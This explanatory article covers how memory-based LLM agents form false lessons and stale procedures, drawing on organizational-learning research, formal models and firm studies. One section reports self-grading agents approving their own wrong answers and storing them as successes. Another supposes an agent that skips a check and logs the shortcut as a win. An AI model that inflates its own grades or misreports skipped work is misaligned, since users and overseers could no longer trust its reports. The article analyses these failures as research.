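# False lessons and outdated procedures in AI agents that learn from stored experience

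## Agents that write down experience, and two ways learning goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as clicking on a web page or running a command, and reading the results. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change as it works, and each new session starts without any record of earlier ones. Many developers therefore give the agent a memory outside the model, consisting of text that a model writes after a task and that software adds to the agent's input before later tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase over many sessions. Without a memory, it retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A memory lets it avoid that fix and begin to collect rules of thumb about the project.

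Such rules of thumb can be false, and even a sound one can keep an agent using a method when a better one is available. Levitt and March (1988) described both problems in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations learn from their past. In superstitious learning, a lesson is convincing but gets cause and effect wrong. In a competency trap, practice with an inferior method keeps a better one from being worth using. Whether agents with a memory make the same two errors depends first on what they do when they learn.

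### One pass through the cycle

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in AlfWorld, a simulated household explored by typing commands, in which an agent was told to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, where the description also mentioned a desk lamp. It took the mug, wrote that it now had to find a lamp, and went to desk 2, which had none. It still wrote that it had found one and twice tried to switch it on, and the run failed.

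The record of such a run, with its task, actions, observations and outcome, is called a trajectory. A model wrote a reflection based on this trajectory: the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and the next attempt should start at desk 1, where the lamp was. The software added the reflection to the agent's input and reset the room. On its second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

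A lesson is a rule, summary or piece of advice that a model infers from trajectories and stores for later. This lesson gave the lamp's location, which was correct and helped the agent. It also said that the agent had searched in the wrong order. That diagnosis fits the record badly, because the lamp was already in view when the agent picked up the mug, and the agent took the mug first again on the successful run. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless present the order of search as the mistake that the agent recognized. If the agent had applied the rule about search order in other rooms, the success of the second attempt would have seemed to confirm it.

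Reflexion keeps only the last one to three reflections and uses them for further attempts at the same task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons from one task to the next. When a task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the agent acts, a language model reads the new trajectory and labels it a success or a failure, without an answer key. A model then turns the trajectory into lessons, following one set of instructions for successes and another for failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The software appends the lessons to the store, so the agent may have read them when it produces the next trajectory.

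Du writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, the goals g, and what the retrieval step R finds in memory M. The update step U then produces the next memory state from the current one, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o, and any reward signal r. Actions determine what goes into memory, and memory influences later actions, so, as Du points out, one bad entry can spoil the memory for many steps. The loop also allows error reproduction, in which a faulty lesson influences new trajectories and a model infers the same fault from them again.

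### What the agents store

A memory can hold the trajectories themselves or something a model has inferred from them. Trajectories are faithful, but Ouyang and colleagues consider them too long and noisy to apply directly to a new task. A lesson inferred from a trajectory is short and easy to apply, but it may be wrong, and a wrong lesson is hard to tell from a right one once the trajectory is gone. A stored procedure, which many developers call a skill or a workflow, is a saved sequence of steps for a kind of task.

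Reflexion stores only lessons. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stores both successful trajectories and lessons in the form of general insights. Its agent retrieves the trajectories as worked examples and also reads the list of insights, which a model draws by comparing failed attempts with successful ones and by looking across several successes. Each insight starts with a score of two. The model votes it up or down as it reads more trajectories, and the insight is removed if its score reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the scores because even a successful run can be a poor one and mislead the model.

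In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract procedures for an agent to store. In the online version, it extracted them from runs that another model had judged successful. The extracting model replaced specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" became a slot for any product name. Procedures can build on one another. For example, the agent got a procedure for finding a place by its name from early map tasks, and later used it as the opening steps of a procedure for getting the place's zip code.

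The basic version of *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) uses a single document. After each answer, a model judges its own work, again without the correct solution, and revises the document, adding what seems useful and removing what seems wrong. Consolidation means rewriting several trajectories or lessons into fewer, more general ones. In Du's example, after a user has corrected a date on three occasions, the agent may keep only the rule that this user prefers the day before the month.

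*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid the loss of detail that can occur when a model rewrites a whole memory at once. One component attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into small edits to an itemized playbook. Each item has counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful.

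Several of these designs decide whether a run succeeded without any outside check. The judge in ReasoningBank agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, although Ouyang and colleagues found that simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. All six designs store memory as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with memory held in a model's parameters or internal activations, and notes that text is easier to inspect and revise. Text is also easier to experiment on, because a researcher can read a lesson, replace or delete it, and run the agent again.

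### Organizations as learners

Levitt and March described organizations as learning "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". These routines include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, and the beliefs that surround them. An organization becomes more likely to use a routine after it succeeds and less likely after it fails, and distinguishes more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. Routines also outlast the people who devised them, so a new employee who follows a rule gets what Levitt and March call "the lessons, but not the history".

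An agent's new session is in much the same position. It receives advice from past runs, usually without access to the runs themselves, though designs such as ExpeL also supply trajectories. The advice is often based on a binary label. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), which simulated firms run by language models over fifty years of technological change, reports that these firms also came to be governed by the routines that encoded their experience. But unlike an agent with fixed weights, which can build up competence only in its stored text, a human firm has people who hold unwritten skills and argue about what past events meant.

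Retrieval also differs. Levitt and March noted that people in organizations find recent and frequently used routines more easily than old ones. They also expected automated retrieval to have a drawback, because its reliability would remove the accidental experiments that happen when someone cannot find the rule and tries something else.

Levitt and March say **superstitious learning** occurs when learning feels compelling but "the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified". In many of their cases, what the organization did hardly affects whether the outcome is judged a success. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so the organization credits the ones it happened to be following and drops the rest. Its early, fairly arbitrary choices therefore determine which routines it becomes committed to. In very bad times nothing works, and the organization keeps changing routines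 without finding a better one. Quickly resetting targets to match the latest results can have the same effect, because landing above or below the target becomes almost a matter of chance. Levitt and March also mention managers whose promotions leave them overconfident about controlling risk, and technicians who form superstitions about a new machine.

An agent that nearly always solves its tasks records whatever it did as a strategy that worked, including steps that made no difference. If the tasks are far too hard for it, it records a new warning after every run.

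The **competency trap** arises because an organization learns which procedure to use and, at the same time, gets better at the ones it uses. In Levitt and March's software example, staff choose some systems over others while becoming more skilled with the ones they choose, so a comparison between systems partly measures past practice. The organization is trapped when good results with an inferior procedure lead it to gain more experience with that procedure, leaving it with too little experience with a superior one to make that one rewarding. Levitt and March's societal examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine.

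Levitt and March quote a learning curve from aircraft production, in which the labor cost of the nth airframe is roughly Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ. Suppose a is 0.3 for two procedures, and the first use costs 100 with the old one and 60 with the new one. After a hundred uses, the old procedure costs about 25. A firm that tries the new one once compares 60 with 25 and goes back to the old one, although the new procedure's cost would have fallen below 25 by about its nineteenth use. Levitt and March add that a firm is less likely to stay trapped in the old procedure when the new one is far better, and that fast learning within the new procedure lowers the risk. Fast learning about which procedure to choose raises the risk, because the organization settles on one before it has given the alternatives a fair trial.

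### What would count as finding these failures in an agent

A lesson in an agent's memory shows superstitious learning only if the evidence doesn't support it and it changes a later choice. A false lesson alone is not enough, because the agent may never retrieve it, or may retrieve it and act sensibly anyway, as the Reflexion agent did when it ignored its own rule about the lamp. Levitt and March's definition includes a feeling of conviction, which has no obvious measure in a language model. A usable substitute is whether the agent follows the lesson even when it has better evidence.

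*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether luck can affect an agent's later choices through the lessons a model writes. A scripted agent chooses between two tools, using a log of each tool's past successes and failures. The experimenter keeps the choice and the evidence behind it fixed but varies the outcome, which is either a success or a temporary failure, and a model writes a lesson from each. A fresh session of the same model then reads one of the lessons or an irrelevant fact and picks a tool for the next run, with the full log in view. If more sessions pick the less reliable tool after reading the lesson from the unlucky failure than after reading the irrelevant fact, then luck has influenced their choice through the lesson.

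Leaving the better tool after one failure is a clear error if the log includes a statement that failures are independent of one another. Without that statement, a reader of the log could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool is now broken, so it is debatable whether the choice is a mistake.

A competency trap takes more evidence to establish. The researcher must know of a better method that the agent could carry out. Use must improve or entrench the inferior method, for instance by adding detail to its stored procedure, while the better method goes untried or gets too little practice to produce better results. The researcher must also compare the agent with the no-memory baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks with nothing stored. If the baseline agent overlooks the better method just as often, the cause is the model rather than its stored experience.

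The puzzles in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* show why these conditions matter. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries all the combinations, stored it and used much the same program from then on. It became entrenched in a good method, which Levitt and March would call advantageous specialization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and solved 14% of the puzzles with a memory, compared with 12% under ordinary prompting without one. It persisted with an inferior method, but hardly because of earlier success.

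A stale procedure was correct when the agent stored it but no longer fits its environment. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, and that similarity search can keep retrieving it because its wording still looks relevant to the task. The zip-code workflow from *Agent Workflow Memory* can illustrate how staleness differs from competency traps and superstition. If the map site moves its search box and the saved steps stop working, the workflow is stale. If the site adds a page that gives the zip code directly, the old steps still work, but an agent that keeps refining them and never tries the page is in a competency trap. If the first successful run happened to include a pointless click, and the agent keeps making that click because the run succeeded, the workflow has contained a superstition from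 the start.

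## Formal models of false lessons and inferior habits

Superstitious learning and competency traps can arise even when the learner reasons carefully. Organization theorists and statisticians have built small mathematical models in which a learner remembers every result, does the arithmetic correctly and picks whatever looks best, yet still gets stuck with a poor method or ends up with a false belief.

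### A competency trap with numbers

Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a recurring task. The old method succeeds 75% of the time and has stopped improving. The new method has a 55% chance of success on its first use, improves by five percentage points with each use and levels off at 90%. The agent knows both current success rates exactly and always picks the method with the higher rate.

The agent picks the old method on the first task. The new method improves only with use, so its rate is still 55% when the second task arrives, and the agent picks the old method again and never switches. The table shows what happens when an agent switches anyway.

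| Use of the new method | Success rate | Difference from the old method, in points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 60% | −15 | −35 |
| 3 | 65% | −10 | −45 |
| 4 | 70% | −5 | −50 |
| 5 | 75% | 0 | −50 |
| 6 | 80% | +5 | −45 |
| 7 | 85% | +10 | −35 |
| 8 | 90% | +15 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | +15 | −5 |
| 10 | 90% | +15 | +10 |

A hundred points equal one expected success, so an agent that switches is at most half an expected success behind one that stays. It catches up by the tenth use, so an agent with nine or fewer tasks left is right to stay. Over a hundred tasks, an agent that switches can expect 13.6 more successes.

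The example assumes that a method improves only through use and that the agent compares only current performance. An agent that considered future performance would switch if it knew the new method would improve, but it can't learn this from experience because it hasn't used the method. The gain of five points per use would come from notes the agent stores, for instance on a new tool's quirks. If those notes don't help, the new method stays at 55% and keeping the old one is not a trap.

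### Why bad first impressions last

The hot stove effect is named after a remark by Mark Twain. In Fujikawa's retelling in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating what has succeeded is enough to bias a learner against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

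Take an option that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that its true average is 0. The learner tries it once, tries it a second time only after a gain, and then estimates its value as the average of the results. Half of all learners lose on the first try, stop, and keep an estimate of −1. A quarter win and then lose, which gives them the correct estimate of 0. The last quarter win twice and end at +1. The average estimate is therefore

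½(−1) + ¼(0) + ¼(+1) = −0.25.

If an option's true value is 0, an estimate of +1 after one lucky try is as wrong as an estimate of −1 after an unlucky one. But the lucky learner tries the option again, which on average halves the error, while the unlucky learner avoids it and so never gets the only evidence that could correct the estimate. If every learner tried the option twice regardless of the first result, the average estimate would be 0.

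This example assumes that the learner gives up the option entirely, which is often unrealistic. A firm that has had poor experiences with one university's graduates may still hire a few when it cannot fill its positions from elsewhere. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that sampling less after a bad result is enough to bias the average downward. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

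The reason is the weight that the first results keep. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, a single further sample leaves it at −2/3. With k first results averaging x̄₁ and n later ones, the expected error of the final average is

Cov(x̄₁, k/(k + n)),

the covariance between the first average and its share of the final one. It is negative whenever better first results lead to more samples. In the +1 or −1 example, the first result has a weight of ½ after a gain and 1 after a loss, which gives −0.25 again. The sign flips for a learner that samples more after bad results, and that learner becomes too optimistic.

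A more sophisticated learner would allow for the small number of samples behind a bad impression, but Denrell found that this only partly helps. Bayesian learners, who weigh each result correctly against what they knew beforehand, are right on average across the population, yet most of them still end up too pessimistic. In one simulation with noisy payoffs, 57.7% believed that their option was worse than average, although only half of the options were. The average balances because the pessimists hold milder and less confident beliefs than the optimists. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that systematic errors can arise even in learners who process information perfectly and know how their sample came about. An agent that stores a lesson such as "tool B is unreliable" without the number of trials can lose even the protection of knowing that the belief is uncertain.

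Similar results hold for standard algorithms in machine learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the recorded average of every option is too low in expectation if two conditions hold. First, a better record for an option never makes the learner less likely to choose it. Second, when the learner does not choose an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Several common algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best record so far. After bad luck with the best option, a greedy learner can keep choosing an inferior one indefinitely. An algorithm that favors options with few trials soon corrects its estimate of the best option, but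 its estimates of the others can stay too low for a long time.

The theorem applies when the option and the time of examining it are both fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the error can be positive when the data also determine when to stop and which option to report. An agent that summarizes its winning method just after a run of successes may therefore overrate that method, even while its records understate how well the dropped methods work.

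### Exploration, exploitation and myopia

In both worked examples, the learner would do better by sometimes choosing what looks worse. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes this as a trade-off between exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use and refinement of what the organization already knows. An organization that only explores spends resources on experiments without developing any of them far enough to benefit, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

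Experience is a poor guide to the right balance between exploration and exploitation because their returns differ. Refining a familiar method usually brings a small, prompt gain that is easy to trace to its cause. The returns to exploration are uncertain, often negative, and slower to arrive, and they may go to another part of the organization. A learner that does more of whatever has visibly worked will therefore drift toward exploitation, and each gain in skill with familiar methods makes the next experiment look less worthwhile.

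Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, distinguished three things that learners overlook: the long run, effects outside their immediate surroundings, and failures. Their example of overlooking the long run is Ford, which became so efficient at building the Model T that it had to close the factory for a considerable time to change over to the Model A. Their example of overlooking distant effects is firms that copy the successful experiments of others. Copying is best for each firm, but it leaves too few firms experimenting. Learners overlook failures because they settle into work they are good at, where they rarely fail, and then expect to do equally well elsewhere.

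This last claim is consistent with the hot stove effect, in which failures weigh too heavily, because the two apply to different options. A learner collects many successes with the method it keeps, which makes it overconfident about that method. It also keeps a few old failures on record for the methods it abandoned, so a single memory store could contain both errors.

Levinthal and March also explain why improvement can prevent discovery. An organization learns at several levels at once, and success at one level reduces the pressure to learn at another. Similarly, an agent that keeps patching a stored procedure fails less often, so it has less reason to look for a different one. They call the opposite problem the failure trap, in which a learner drops each new idea before practicing it enough to make it work, then tries another that fails in the same way.

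Learning also tends to make performance more uniform, and March showed that this can reduce the chance of an outstanding result even as the average rises. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and practice raises the mean to 0.3 while halving the standard deviation. The chance of a score above 2 then falls from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 3,000. This change helps a user who needs every run to be acceptable but hurts one who runs an agent many times and keeps only the best answer.

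### How learning speed matters

The first example also shows why an agent is more likely to fall into a trap if it chooses among routines hastily, and less likely if it improves quickly within a new one. Levitt and March credit this finding to Herriott, Levinthal and March (1985). An agent that tries the new method once and then decides will compare 60% with 75% and go back to the old one. An agent that alternates between the methods for ten tasks before deciding will have used the new one five times, so it will compare 80% with 75% and switch. If the new method's success rate rose by 25 points per use instead of five, a single trial would be enough, because the next use would succeed 80% of the time.

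Changing beliefs slowly also protects against the hot stove effect. Suppose an agent correctly believes that a tool works 80% of the time and would switch to another if its estimate fell below 60%. If it gives each new result half the weight, one failure lowers the estimate to 40% and the agent switches. If it gives each new result a tenth of the weight, one failure lowers the estimate only to 72%, and the agent switches only after three failures in a row. Denrell and March point out that a slow learner also stays longer with bad options.

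*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of organizations choosing among many options, finds that when results are noisy, changing beliefs slowly works well in combination with nearly always choosing the option that currently looks best. If one trial reveals an option's true value, the difficulty is finding good options, so the learner needs deliberate exploration.

March found that slow learning can also help groups. He simulated 50 people with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions, and a shared code of official beliefs. In each period, people adopted the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code shifted toward the majority view among people who were more accurate than it was. Nobody observed the answers directly. The code became most accurate when it adjusted quickly to the people and they adjusted slowly to it. When people conform quickly, they also adopt the code's errors,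 and soon nobody holds a different belief that could correct them.

March then let each fact change with a probability of 2% per period. Accuracy rose at first but eventually fell to chance, because everyone had come to agree and nothing could alter their shared beliefs. Replacing 10% of the people per period with untrained newcomers prevented this decline, although the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced.

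Agents that all read and follow the same memory store at the start of every session would be an extreme case of fast conformity. Whether they would suffer in the same way depends on March's assumption that information about individual performance is not kept up to date. *Fast learning and sustained exploration* reports that slow learning's advantage depends on this assumption. When the information is current, fast learners catch up with the leaders by different routes, so there are more good examples to copy and exploration increases.

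### When the agent grades itself

The hot stove models assume that the learner sees the true result of each try. But many agents judge their own runs, so a method that fails can be stored in memory as a success. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how often models approved their own wrong answers to factual questions. The rates were 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

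They also modeled what follows when the agent relies on those answers later. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much bad memories harm its work. If it approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and correct ones with probability s, the share of wrong memories moves toward

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

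Suppose e₀ is 40%, s is 90% and ℓ is 41%. If bad memories did no harm, 23% of trusted memories would be wrong. With κ at 0.38, about the value that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on database queries, that share settles at about 34% and the error rate at 53%. This increase is a form of error reproduction. A polluted memory can still help. On the same kind of task, their self-grading agent answered 54.0% of queries correctly, compared with 52.4% for an agent without memory.

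### Predictions for agents

The hot stove models predict that a false lesson from a failure should outlast an equally false lesson from a success. A researcher could test this by giving some agents a false warning about a tool and others false praise for it, then counting how many tasks each group needs to correct its belief. The difference should shrink if the researcher makes the agents retry the tool or shows them how it would have performed. It should also shrink, and could reverse, if the agents grade themselves leniently, because the retries that should expose the false praise would seem to confirm it. Some agents respond to a failure by trying the same method again, as a coding agent does when it debugs a program. Denrell's result about the sign of the bias implies that these agents may come to overrate the methods they struggled with.

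Models of competency traps predict that an agent's average score can rise even if the agent never finds the best method. An agent that beats the no-memory baseline may therefore still be in a trap. A test for traps should include a better method that starts out worse. Agents are likely to escape more often when each use of the new method yields more useful notes, and less often when they choose between methods after a single trial.

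No model can establish how often agents meet these conditions. A better method may seldom start out worse, and a language model's training may lead it to treat a tool as reliable despite one bad result. The two worked examples also leave out the long sequences of steps that agents work through. *From T mazes to Labyrinths* (2012) points out that learning is harder when a result appears only after a series of actions. If an agent's twentieth step fails, it has to work out which of the previous nineteen caused the failure, and it may write a false lesson even if it samples every option equally.

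## Evidence from firms and from people in experiments

Companies and people seem to make both of the errors that the models predict, though this is hard to prove. A company's records show what it did and how it fared, but seldom what its managers believed or what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In an experiment, the researcher can know the better method in advance, but participants have minutes or hours of practice at a game rather than years in an industry.

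### Perceived and actual success in bank mergers

In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) looked for superstitious learning in American banks that bought other banks. Changes in regulation between 1985 and 1995 let banks expand across state lines, and many made a series of acquisitions. In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions and had not been bought, 51 replied. He dropped incomplete replies and banks with fewer than five acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 acquisitions.

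One senior manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo counted the top two ratings as successes. He measured perceived success before each deal as the share of the bank's earlier deals with one of those two ratings. He measured actual success by comparing the buyer's stock returns over the three years after the deal with those of companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

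The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to the returns, with a correlation of 0.06. Banks that rated more of their past deals as successful tended to do worse on the next one. When the share of deals rated successful was one standard deviation higher, or about 38 percentage points, the bank's return over the three years after its next deal was about 21 points lower. This estimate controls for the size of both banks, the quality of the target, whether the two operated in the same area and how fully the buyer absorbed the target.

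Zollo saw that this result could have another explanation, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody becomes overconfident. He therefore also tested whether perceived success did more harm in banks that had made more acquisitions, as it should if experience builds confidence faster than competence. He also tested two possible remedies. One was codification, measured by the number of written tools a bank had for acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models. The other was variety, measured by how much the earlier targets had differed in profitability before the purchase.

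All three predictions held. The table uses Zollo's regression coefficients to calculate what one standard deviation more perceived success meant for different banks.

| Type of bank | Difference in three-year return, in points |
|---|---|
| Average in experience, codification and variety | −14 |
| About ten more earlier acquisitions | −32 |
| About four more written tools | +5 |
| More varied acquisitions, by one standard deviation | 0 |
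| About ten more acquisitions and four more tools | −13 |

Heavy codification removes the problem at a bank with average experience. But the last row shows that the same number of tools leaves much of the harm in place at a bank that has made many acquisitions, so Zollo's conclusion that heavy codification removes the problem entirely is too broad.

Zollo attributes the benefit to managers pooling what they know, measuring results more carefully and spelling out their reasoning when they write a manual or review a finished deal. Another possible explanation is that well-run banks may be more likely both to write manuals and to judge their deals soberly. An agent's memory also consists of written text, but it may not get the same protection, because a model that writes a note by itself after each run doesn't compare different people's accounts. Zollo also counted tools without checking whether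 the advice in them was true.

The study has other weaknesses. The managers rated all the deals in 1996, when they already knew how the later ones had turned out, and a manager disappointed by a recent deal may have remembered earlier ones more favorably. A bank's stock price also reflects much besides one acquisition, and with 167 deals among 29 banks in a decade, many of the three-year periods overlap. Most importantly, Zollo measured neither the managers' confidence nor any specific belief about what makes a merger work. He found the pattern that overconfidence would produce. He calls it a confidence trap and treats it as a special case of superstitious learning.

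### Why rare decisions with unclear results mislead

Zollo argues that superstition can start before anyone asks what caused an outcome, because managers may not know whether the outcome was good. After one bank absorbs another, the acquired bank no longer has separate accounts to examine. The buyer also makes many connected decisions in a short time about branches, computer systems, products and staff, so even if the result were clear, managers could not tell which decision mattered. Managers who cannot judge their past results may instead measure their skill by the number of deals they have completed.

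Rarity makes this worse, as Zollo stresses in the published version of the study, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*. Suppose every deal has an even chance of success however the bank handles it. One bank in eight will succeed in its first three deals, and anything it did in all three will look like the reason. A factory that repeats a task thousands of times would soon discover such a mistake. *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, an essay on how organizations interpret infrequent events, adds that organizations have to agree on an interpretation as well as find the right one. An explanation that everyone at the bank accepts helps them get on with the next deal, even if it is wrong.

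Zollo's example is Banc One, which had converted the computer systems of many banks it had bought. One subsidiary in Colorado had begun moving to new systems before the purchase. Banc One tried to finish that move and convert the subsidiary to its own systems at the same time, and a long period of instability followed. Zollo attributes the failure partly to overconfidence in established routines. The Colorado project may also have been harder than the others.

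Acting on a false belief can also produce evidence for it. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, an account of research by the MIT System Dynamics Group, describes managers who see a machine operator make a defective part. The cause may be a fault in the production process, which is hard to see and may lie far from the machine. The managers blame the worker and demand more effort. Output rises for a while, which seems to prove them right. But workers under pressure cut corners and have less time to fix the process, so defects increase, output falls and the managers push even harder.

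This is a human version of error reproduction, and it can start without bad luck. The managers correctly observe that pressure raised output, but wrongly attribute the later decline to the workers as well. An agent could make the same mistake if it skipped a slow check, finished sooner and recorded the shortcut as a success, while the errors the check would have caught appeared in a later run.

The same article compares two projects at one electronics manufacturer. In the first, a manager asked why parts sat in inventory for so long and encouraged staff to experiment. The average production time fell from more than 15 days to less than one. In the second, a design team spent two years writing a detailed development process for engineers to follow. The company estimated that it reached 80% of its goal for adopting new design software but only 20% of its other goals. The MIT group blames superstitious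 learning for the second result. But the projects also involved different kinds of work, and two projects are too few to separate the two possible causes.

### Polaroid and core rigidities

The usual evidence for competency traps in firms comes from detailed histories of single companies. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) studies how Polaroid responded to digital photography. Polaroid sold its instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on film. Its managers also believed in large research projects that would create their own markets. Both approaches had served the company well. Davies, in an MIT lecture on technology strategy, puts its growth from the late 1940s to the late 1970s at 23% a year in sales and 17% in profit.

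Gavetti retells what happened next in *The Business Case For An Open Mind* (Tuck School of Business). Polaroid began investing in digital imaging in the early 1980s, and its engineers first tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures. The technology was not ready, so they turned to a camera without a printer. By 1993 they had a working prototype of a megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first in the world. Senior managers saw no profit in a camera that used no film and moved the engineers to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001. *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (The National, 2021) reproduces a company flow chart from 1985 that gives an idea of how the managers thought. Every line of work on it leads to a single box labeled "Instant Hard Copy".

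Polaroid's case only partly fits the idea of a competency trap, because its engineers had plenty of practice with digital cameras and were ahead of nearly everyone. The company lacked experience in making money from cameras instead of film. Its technical skill didn't help, because the people who decided what to sell had learned that profits come from film.

The case also does not establish that the camera would have saved Polaroid. The managers may have been right that they would earn little from it, and Gavetti judges their decision knowing that the company went bankrupt. The choice of cases is another problem. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that Kodak's failure to move from film to digital photography has become a standard example, and that most accounts blame inertia. A company that stayed with a profitable product while its rivals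 wasted money on a new technology is much less likely to become a standard example. Without such companies for comparison, nobody can say how often persistence leads to failure.

Dorothy Leonard-Barton's 1992 study of core rigidities partly avoids this problem because it covered 20 product and process development projects in five firms instead of the downfall of one. A core capability is something a company does especially well, and it becomes a core rigidity when it gets in the way of something new. Leonard-Barton located both in employees' skills, technical systems, management systems and shared values. For example, a firm that excels at one kind of engineering may give that discipline its best people and the most respect, and a project that depends on another discipline then suffers. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, complain that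 later researchers reduced the idea to a general downside of capabilities and paid little attention to these four parts.

The distinction is useful for agents, whose stored procedures correspond to only some of the parts. A developer can quickly delete a procedure from an agent's memory, but this may change little if the surrounding software and the way the developer scores results also favor the old method.

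### Persistence after success

In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) compared firms that kept their strategies with firms that changed them after the US government suddenly removed controls on prices and on the entry of new competitors in two industries. They followed 25 airlines for five years before and after deregulation in 1978, and 125 trucking companies for five years before and after deregulation in 1980. They measured persistence by how little seven financial and operating ratios changed after deregulation. For the airlines, these included marketing costs per mile and the balance between first and economy class.

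Firms that had been more profitable than their industry before deregulation changed less afterward. An airline whose earlier profitability was one standard deviation higher scored 0.83 standard deviations higher on persistence, after controlling for its size, the variety of its markets and any change of chief executive. The figure for trucking was 0.24. Performance also fell most at the firms that persisted most, by 0.82 standard deviations in airlines but only 0.13 in trucking, where the result was borderline significant.

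Regression to the mean may account for part of the second result. Audia and colleagues measured the change in each firm's performance from before deregulation to after it, and firms that had been doing very well had more room to fall. Those firms also persisted more, and the analysis of performance did not control for earlier performance. The airline figure is also fragile because there were only 25 airlines and the largest were also the most persistent. Without any controls, the correlation between persistence and the change in performance was −0.39 in airlines and −0.12 in trucking. The airline sample included only companies that operated throughout the ten years, so it omits those that went out of business, whether they had persisted or changed.

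Audia and colleagues then recreated a version of this situation in a laboratory, using a computer simulation in which 168 university students each ran a cellular phone company for 13 rounds. Each company started with a market share of 7% and aimed for 25%. For the first eight rounds, the way to grow was to enter new markets, buy network capacity and spend more and more on advertising and sales staff. Every student then received a warning, after which the simulated government deregulated the industry and growth slowed. After that, price cuts and alliances worked best, and further spending on advertising and sales brought little.

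The experimenters had given some students, chosen at random, better advice at the start so that they would do better in the early rounds. After deregulation, these students kept raising their advertising and sales spending more than the others did (a standardized effect of 0.40), and the students who raised it most lost the most profit. Most students had noticed the change, since they agreed at the end that the government had made decisions affecting the whole industry, but how strongly they agreed was unrelated to how much they persisted.

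Questionnaires and records of what the students looked up suggest how success had its effect. Successful students were more satisfied, set higher goals, had more confidence in their ability and believed more strongly that advertising and sales spending would keep working. They asked for about as much information as the others, but less of it from executives who had criticized the company's decisions. When Audia and colleagues controlled for all these measures, the remaining effect of success was small and no longer statistically significant. In an agent, the nearest equivalent to consulting critics less would be a retrieval step that favors notes that agree with the current plan.

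Random assignment rules out many alternative explanations for the industry data, such as differences in firm size and internal politics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of success. The successful groups had received detailed suggestions about which strategies would work, so they may have persisted because someone had told them what to do. The loss of profit is even less informative, because the experimenters wrote the formulas that made the old strategy unprofitable. The experiment does show that people with good advice and good results can keep using a strategy for several rounds after it becomes unprofitable, even when they know the rules have changed. In the terms used for agents, their strategy had become a stale procedure, and past success may have made them slower to give it up.

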